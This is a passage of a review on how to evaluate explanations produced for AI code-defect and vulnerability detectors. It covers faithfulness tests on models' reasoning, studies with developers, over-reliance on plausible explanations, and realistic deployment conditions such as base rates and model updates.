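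GPT-5 did far better in Lu and colleagues' study, but it had the easier task of deciding whether two short descriptions named the same cause, whereas the jury had to grade a whole analysis on three levels. Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to be better judges. They add that human labels cannot be used to validate judges once they surpass people, and that running the claimed exploit could be a stronger test.

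### Did the reasoning produce the verdict?

A model's report can name the true cause of a flaw even though the model reached its verdict some other way. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, which means that the text describes how the model reached its decision, from causal faithfulness, which means that the decision depended on the text. An explanation written after the verdict cannot have caused it, but could still describe the process accurately.

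#### Editing the reasoning

One way to test causal faithfulness is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues did this in *Breaking the Chain* (2026) with 788 short Python functions from the CRUXEval benchmark. Each model first traced the value of every variable and then predicted the function's output. Suppose a function sets `x` to 3, doubles it and returns `x + 1`. The correct trace ends with `x` at 6, and the output is 7. If the researchers change the 6 to 8, a model that relies on the trace should answer 9.

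They compared two scores:

$$F_{\text{ID}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[C(m_i)=y_i\big]$$

$$F_{\text{Strong}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[C(m_i)=y_i \text{ and } C(m_i^{*})=y_i^{*}\big]$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's trace, $y_i$ its answer and $C(m_i)$ the answer that the trace implies. An asterisk marks the edited trace and the answer the model gives after seeing it. When the edited cases were counted as well, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.16 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.60 to 0.43 for Llama 3.1 70B.

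A model that still answers 7 has probably worked out the result from the code again. That is sensible when the trace contains an inserted mistake, but it means the trace did not determine the answer. Another version of the test replaced a wrong trace with a correct one. Models generally followed these corrections less often than they followed inserted mistakes, so a developer who corrects a model's reasoning can't assume that its conclusion will change to match.

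Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's own reasoning. They tested 12 open models on seven kinds of task, including 861 programming problems. An output counted as faithful only if the inserted reasoning changed the model's reasoning or answer and the model never switched position without explaining why. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs across all tasks were unfaithful, and the failures were concentrated in mathematics and code.

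This standard counts some desirable behaviour as unfaithful. A model that ignores the inserted mistake and writes a correct program fails the test, even though its own reasoning might have determined the program without the interference. The test is also hard to run on commercial models, because many don't allow users to edit the reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the flawed reasoning in an ordinary message instead, models often treated it as coming from the user.

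#### Intervening inside the model

Li and colleagues ran the test closest to vulnerability detection. They had DeepSeek-14B reread its own analyses and looked for a direction in its internal activations that indicated whether an analysis identified a vulnerability. They found one, but this proved little because a classifier given only the text did about as well.

They then removed that direction while the model wrote new analyses. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions, a borderline effect (p = 0.051). The statement identifying a vulnerability disappeared in 13 of the 27 cases that originally had one. The effect on verdicts suggests that something inside the model related to identifying vulnerabilities influenced them, but it doesn't show that the specific cause stated in a report did.

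#### Evidence from outside software engineering

Automatic measures of faithfulness may mostly detect wrong answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several measures with human labels for about 1,300 explanations. It scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that the measure ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful explanation above a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

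Knowing only whether the answer was wrong gave a score of 0.70, which matched or beat every purpose-built measure. One standard measure deletes one reasoning step at a time and records how much the answer's probability changes. It scored 0.35, tending to rate the unfaithful explanations as more faithful than the faithful ones. A GPT-4o-mini judge scored 0.78 overall, but only 0.68 when the answer was wrong. The other measures were no better than chance on wrong answers.

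These results come from logic, mathematics, biology and general-knowledge questions, so they may not apply to code. The labels come from people who read the explanations but could not observe how the models reached their answers, so a measure could disagree with the labels and still be right about a model.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit models' explanations of their own answers. The same model can give different answers and reasons for the same input, and asking for an explanation can itself change the answer. An evaluator therefore has to repeat each test several times to separate the effect of an edit from ordinary variation between runs.

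#### Predicting what the model will do next

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations without editing the model's reasoning. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should make the prediction more accurate, and the paper finds that models' explanations do.

The fixed versions in vulnerability datasets could serve as the slightly different questions. If a model flags `nntp_fetch_headers` because `fc.messages` may be null, an observer would expect it not to flag the version that adds a null check. But Claude Sonnet 5 flagged both versions in 42% of the pairs that Hu and colleagues tested. In those pairs, even a report that correctly named the original flaw would have given a reason that was not necessary for the verdict, because the model also flagged the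 code without that flaw.

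## Tests with developers and conditions of use

An explanation can identify the right cause without helping the developer who reads it. Testing whether it helps requires a study with people, and its conclusions depend on what it measures.

| Measure | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | People would rather have this explanation than another | Whether it is accurate or improves their work |
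| Stated trust | People say they would rely on the tool | Whether they rely on it only when it is right |
| Predicting the model's next answer | People have learned how the model behaves | Whether they can find faults |
| Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones | People can tell when the model is wrong | Whether they can repair the fault |
| Time to find the fault | The work goes faster | Whether speed came at the cost of accuracy |
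| Correctness of the fix | People repair the fault | Whether the explanation describes the model |

To test whether people can predict the detector's next answer, researchers could show developers its verdict on the 20-line function, with the explainer's five lines marked, and ask whether the detector would still flag the function after a change to line 8. Developers who saw the marked lines should predict this better than developers who saw only the verdict.

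Studies have to report developers' accuracy separately for correct and incorrect model outputs. Suppose a detector flags 100 functions, 50 of them correctly. Without explanations, developers accept 35 of the correct warnings and 15 of the false ones. With explanations, they accept 43 and 23. The explanations only led them to accept eight more warnings of each kind, so their overall accuracy stays at 70%. A study that used only the correct warnings would report a rise from 70% to 86%.

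### Controls

One group should see the model's output without an explanation, since otherwise any benefit might come from the output itself.

Another group should see an explanation that looks plausible but contains no information about the prediction. This could be five random lines highlighted in the same colours as the real explanation, or a fluent paragraph about vulnerabilities in general if the real explanation is prose. If developers do just as well with the uninformative explanation, the real one helped only by making them look at the code longer or feel more confident.

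The study also needs cases in which the model is wrong, and participants shouldn't know which ones they are. In *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues*, Ledel and Herbold (2022) planned to have three raters score LIME and SHAP explanations for 3,092 issue reports, covering right and wrong predictions, without seeing the correct label. The plan only involves ratings, but it could show whether people rate explanations of wrong predictions lower.

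A poor choice of comparison can determine a study's result in advance. *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) describes a ten-participant study that compared correct vulnerability locations from a new tool, WAVES, with incorrect ones from LineVul. Correct locations should help more than incorrect ones whichever tool they come from, so this comparison can't show that WAVES is more useful.

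### What developers prefer

Roy and colleagues surveyed 42 practitioners about XMENTOR, a VS Code plugin that merges LIME, SHAP and BreakDown explanations of defect predictions into one list. According to the abstract, nearly 90% preferred the merged explanations. In the detailed results, the figure is 86%, or 32 of the 37 people who installed the plugin. Thirty-three of those 37 said they would definitely recommend it.

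Roy and colleagues collected participants' opinions, as Jiarpakdee and colleagues did in their survey of 20 practitioners. Roy and colleagues report no task with a right answer. They explained to participants how merging resolves conflicts between explainers before asking what they thought of it, which probably encouraged favourable answers.

People can also prefer a merged explanation that hides useful information. In the paper's example with seven metrics, the merged top five includes a metric that is evidence for a defect only in SHAP's explanation and has no effect in LIME's or BreakDown's. A developer would have to open the separate explanations to see this disagreement, and a few participants said they sometimes wanted to see them.

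*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study that measured both preference and accuracy. Twenty students and professionals judged from screenshots whether security warnings were real. They used Qodana, an existing static analysis tool, and a prototype in which GPT-4 explained the warnings. Thirteen preferred the prototype, and its explanations averaged 4.24 out of 6, compared with 3.45 for Qodana.

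The prototype did not significantly improve participants' accuracy in classifying warnings in either group. The ten people who used the prototype first classified 52% of warnings correctly with it and 56% with Qodana. The ten who used Qodana first classified 30% correctly with the prototype and 24% with Qodana. Groups of ten are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

### Reasoning text in coding agents

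Coding agents often display their reasoning as a separate message. In *Useful but Unwieldy*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 36 people (26 from a large technology company and 10 from a university) about these messages and interviewed four of the participants. Each participant also read one sample exchange with the agent Cline.

Participants valued the messages for transparency and for checking the agent's work, but many found them too long or too technical. Some felt the agent was talking to itself. One engineer said the text made his experience worse when the answer was correct but became important when it contained errors.

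Engineers say they need the reasoning when the output is wrong, which is a good reason to include wrong outputs in a study. But if they read the reasoning only after they notice an error, it can't help them with errors they overlook. Catalan and colleagues collected only perceptions, so they can't say whether reading the reasoning helped anyone find the cause of an error.

### Trust and agreement in code review

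Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, compared what people say about a tool with what they do. They recruited 34 people with programming experience through the website Prolific. Each participant reviewed nine small code changes from a public Python repository and accepted or rejected each one. GPT-4o provided a recommendation for every change.

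For three changes, participants saw only the recommendation. For another three, they also saw a list of reasons. For the remaining three, they saw the reasons and highlighted code, and could point at a highlight to see a detailed explanation.

| | Recommendation only | Reasons added | Reasons and inline explanations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (out of 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreement with the recommendation | 67% | 89% | 77% |
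| Average time per change | 164 s | 148 s | 166 s |

Participants trusted the fullest explanations most but agreed most often when they saw only the reasons. After correction for multiple comparisons, trust was significantly higher with full explanations than with none, and agreement was significantly higher with only the reasons than with none. No other differences, including those in time, were significant.

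Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give people more to question, which might make their trust better calibrated. The experiment can't test this because every recommendation matched the project's real decision, so someone who accepted them all without reading the code would have had a perfect score. Measured against the project's decisions, each disagreement was a mistake, and participants made 12 more mistakes in 102 decisions with full explanations than with reasons alone.

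Many participants probably didn't read the full explanations. The reasons averaged 320 words and the inline explanations another 473, yet half of the reviews in this condition took 130 seconds or less, including time spent reading the code. Faulty shuffling also paired some code changes with some conditions more often than others, so differences between the changes may explain part of the results.

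### When the model is wrong

An explanation can make a wrong prediction more convincing, and some studies count this as success. In *Towards Human-interpretable Explanation in Code Clone Detection using LLM-based Post Hoc Explainer*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to explain the predictions of GraphCodeBERT, a model that decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing. They gave GPT-4 the two pieces of code, GraphCodeBERT's prediction, and four or eight examples of its other predictions.

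The paper reports up to 98% correct explanations. A script counted an explanation as correct if its use of the word "clone" or "non-clone" matched GraphCodeBERT's prediction. GPT-4's prompt included that prediction, so GPT-4 could pass the check by repeating it.

Two of the researchers, not outside developers, read 20 explanations for ten pairs of programs, and a third helped to settle disagreements. They judged 15 correct, which again meant that the explanation matched GraphCodeBERT's verdict. But GraphCodeBERT was wrong about six of the ten pairs, and nine of the 15 "correct" explanations justified a wrong verdict. An explanation that contradicted GraphCodeBERT on one of those six pairs would have counted as incorrect, although it might have saved a developer from a mistake.

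The researchers also rated 19 of the 20 explanations as good, though their agreement was only fair (Cohen's kappa of 0.38). Fourteen explanations contained unhelpful lines of code. In one example, GPT-4 explained the match partly by noting that both programs open a file and print "Case #", which nearly every entry in that programming contest does.

Kaufman and Murali (2026) ran a much stronger test in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's result breaks a stated condition. 86 Python programmers each judged about ten assertions written by language models, half of them wrong. Some assertions had no comment. Others had a comment that either described the assertion exactly or misdescribed it by leaving out a condition, adding one, or both.

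Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. For a function that returns the sorted, unique elements two lists share, only 10% of participants noticed that the assertion failed when a list contained duplicates.

Exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment. Comments that left out a condition are similar to the plausible but empty control. Participants who saw these incomplete comments were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw no comment, but were significantly more confident (4.25 compared with 3.99 out of 5). The only significant difference in accuracy was between incomplete and exact comments.

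These comments described code rather than explaining a model's decision, so the result may not carry over to attributions. The result does fit findings from other fields. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI whether or not the AI was right. Making people attempt the task before seeing the AI's answer reduced this over-reliance but took more effort.

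People may accept wrong outputs because they can't spot the error or because they don't look for it. To separate the two, *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) encouraged participants to distrust the AI and rewarded them for doing so. Any errors they still missed were more likely to be ones they couldn't spot.

### Studies that measured performance

Few studies have measured whether explanations help developers do their work, and most of these explain something other than a defect or vulnerability prediction.

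*XSearch* (2026) presents a code search model that highlights which lines of a result match which words of the query. In each of 20 tasks, participants had to pick the one correct piece of code from five candidates. The ten who saw the highlights were right 80% of the time and took 1,775 seconds on average. The ten who saw only the code were right 69.5% of the time and took 2,863 seconds. Both differences were significant. The tasks required participants to reject plausible errors, but no group saw random highlights for comparison.

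The researchers say that the groups had similar backgrounds and that intermediate programmers benefited most, with accuracy rising from 45% to 85%. But the published averages are possible only if each group had one intermediate programmer, with five experts and four novices in the group with highlights and three experts and six novices in the other. Novices were almost equally accurate in both groups (76% and 75%), so the overall improvement may partly reflect who was in each group.

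In *Show Me Why It's Correct*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested iFix, a tool that helps developers choose between automatically generated patches. It shows the values that variables take when the program runs with each patch. Each of 28 participants fixed three bugs, one with iFix, one with an older tool called InPaFer and one by reading the patches without help.

| | iFix | InPaFer | No tool |
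|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who chose the correct patch | 28 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 20 of 28 |
| Average time | 7.5 min | 11.1 min | 11.8 min |
| Participants confident in their choice | 21 | 10 | 7 |

Here confidence and accuracy rose together. This may be because iFix shows how each patch behaves, which a developer can check, and doesn't explain why a model wrote the patch. iFix also groups similar patches, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the runtime values from that of a shorter list. A correct patch was always available, whereas in practice all the patches may be wrong. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which receiving a plausible but incorrect patch lowered developers' success rate by 65%.

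After their preliminary study, Johnson and colleagues redesigned their tool, SAFE. A static analysis tool still finds the vulnerability, but a language-model agent must now read the project and the rule behind the warning before explaining the vulnerability. In an experiment, 24 participants each used both versions, and the odds of proposing a correct fix were 2.6 times higher with the new one. For example, this would correspond to an increase from 50% to about 72% correct fixes, or from 80% to about 91%.

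Usability ratings also rose, from 77.3 to 85.0 out of 100, while trust didn't change. The study found no clear difference in how long participants took or how accurately they judged whether warnings were real, and Johnson and colleagues treat these results as inconclusive. In interviews, participants said they based their trust on their own reading of the code and valued the new explanations for taking them to the right place quickly. The experiment shows that the redesign helped but not which part of it did, because the two versions differed in several ways and there was no condition without explanations.

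How researchers check a fix matters too. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan to have about 60 freelance developers repair vulnerable Python programs with and without a language model. Participants can run visible tests, but hidden tests then try other ways to exploit the same flaw. A patch that passes the functional tests but fails any security test counts as a fake fix.

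In a pilot with eight doctoral students, 50% of the patches written with a language model passed all the hidden security tests, compared with 44% of those written without one. The only two fake fixes came from people working without the model. The sample is too small to support a conclusion, and the experiment tested language-model help in general rather than explanations specifically. The same tests would work well in a study of explanations, because an explanation that highlights only the triggering line could lead a developer to block one attack without fixing the cause.

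None of these experiments tested LIME or SHAP explanations of a defect predictor, and none asked developers to predict a model's next answer.

### Conditions that benchmarks leave out

#### Later code

A team trains its model on existing code and uses it on code that developers write afterwards. An evaluation should do the same, and should train the model only on labels available on the training date. Suppose a file from January has a bug that nobody reports until June. A team training a model in March would have to label that file as clean, so an evaluator who trains on the June label gives the model information that no team would have had.

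The evaluator should then measure fidelity and line matching separately for each later period. In the LINE-DP experiment, defective lines were ranked almost as well on the next release as on the same one. The experiment used a simple model on nine projects, so the result may not hold for other models or longer gaps. For written explanations, the test should use vulnerabilities disclosed after the language model's training data ends, because the model may otherwise repeat a public description of the bug from that data.

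#### Realistic proportions of faulty code

Suppose a detector flags 80% of vulnerable functions and 10% of safe ones. If half of 10,000 functions are vulnerable, 89% of its warnings are correct. If 100 are vulnerable, it flags 80 of them along with 990 safe functions, and only 7.5% of its warnings are correct.

An explanation that is harmless when half of the warnings are correct can be harmful when most are false. In the earlier example, half of the warnings were correct. Explanations raised the acceptance of correct warnings from 70% to 86% and of false ones from 30% to 46%, so accuracy stayed at 70%. With 80 correct and 990 false warnings, the same change would lower accuracy from 70% to 56%. Developers would accept about 13 more real vulnerabilities and 158 more false alarms.

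Studies with developers should therefore use a realistic mix of warnings, or report the two acceptance rates so that a team can do this calculation with its own numbers. Line-matching scores can't provide this information because they usually cover only correctly flagged functions.

Rebalancing the training data, as Roy and colleagues did by adding synthetic defective files, can also distort explanations. SHAP and BreakDown start from the average prediction, which can be close to 50% on rebalanced data even when few real files are defective. A file with a predicted risk of 30% would then get an explanation of why its risk is low, although 30% may be far above the real proportion of defective files.

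#### Causes in several files

Evaluators should report results separately for faults whose cause is in the file on screen and for those whose cause is elsewhere. They should also record whether the explanation includes the path from the cause to the point where the fault takes effect. In about a quarter of the cases in InterPVD, the fix and the point where the fault takes effect were in different functions.

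The early SAFE prototype couldn't adequately explain vulnerabilities that spanned several files, because GPT-4 received only the warning and nearby code. Johnson and colleagues showed a later version to 19 practitioners and researchers, who called the step-by-step view of how unsafe data moves through the program its best feature. The redesigned version can trace that data across the project. The overall rise in correct fixes doesn't show how much this tracing contributed, so a separate result for vulnerabilities that span several files would be useful.

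In one bug from the iFix study, a test in Apache Commons Math fails because a calculation two calls away multiplies 2,250,000 by 3,001, and the result is too large for the variable type. The product becomes negative, so its square root is not a number. An explanation that covered only the failing test would give a developer little idea of what to change, but iFix shows the values in all three methods.

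#### Model updates

When a team replaces its model, it should generate explanations for the same files with the old and new versions. Files whose predictions changed should have different explanations. For the rest, the team can measure how many of the top reasons changed and compare this with the variation between repeated runs on one model. The changes can be large. Shin and colleagues found that when the training data came from a different version of the project, LIME's top reasons overlapped only a little more than expected by chance.

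Providers can withdraw or replace the language models that run on their servers. Biolo and colleagues accept only models with a stable version name and no announced retirement date during the study. Results from studies with people can also become outdated. Gao and colleagues collected their data in May 2025 with GPT-4o, and reviews from a newer model might be harder to fault or more persuasive when wrong.

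#### Cost per explanation

Using an explainer takes computing time, developers' reading time and sometimes fees for a language model. In Warnecke and colleagues' benchmark, the slowest explainer needed thousands of times as much computing time as the fastest.

In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, people took about 20 seconds longer with an exact comment than with none, and their accuracy didn't significantly improve. If reading an explanation added 20 seconds for each of the 1,070 warnings in the example above, the total would be almost six hours, or about four and a half minutes for each of the 80 real vulnerabilities. The most useful figure is therefore the total time per correctly repaired fault, with and without explanations.

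Calculating the success rate across all stages requires following the same warnings from detection to repair. Multiplying separate results can be misleading. If a detector finds 80% of faults and its explanations are right 60% of the time, the share of faults found and correctly explained is 48% only if the 60% was measured on the faults it found. *X-LocVul* avoids multiplying its results because its experiments on detection, location and explanation used different samples.

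#### Evidence from companies

Several of these conditions combined at Meta. Nearly all the changes that its model would hold back are harmless, so most engineers who read an explanation have no defect to find. This may partly explain why most responses to the highlights were negative, although the complaints were about irrelevant code.

A scan can produce hundreds of warnings, which was a related problem for the practitioners and researchers who tried SAFE. The most experienced of the six who completed a survey gave the explanations the highest trust rating and the tool the lowest usefulness rating. This person said people often lack the motivation to start on a thousand findings. Ranking the warnings might solve that, but better explanations of individual warnings would not.

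A company that already uses a detector could test whether explanations help developers by showing them for a random half of its warnings. It could compare the two halves on how many real faults developers fix, how many they wrongly dismiss and how long each decision takes. To count the wrongly dismissed faults, it would have to wait for later failures or have experts review a sample of the dismissed warnings.
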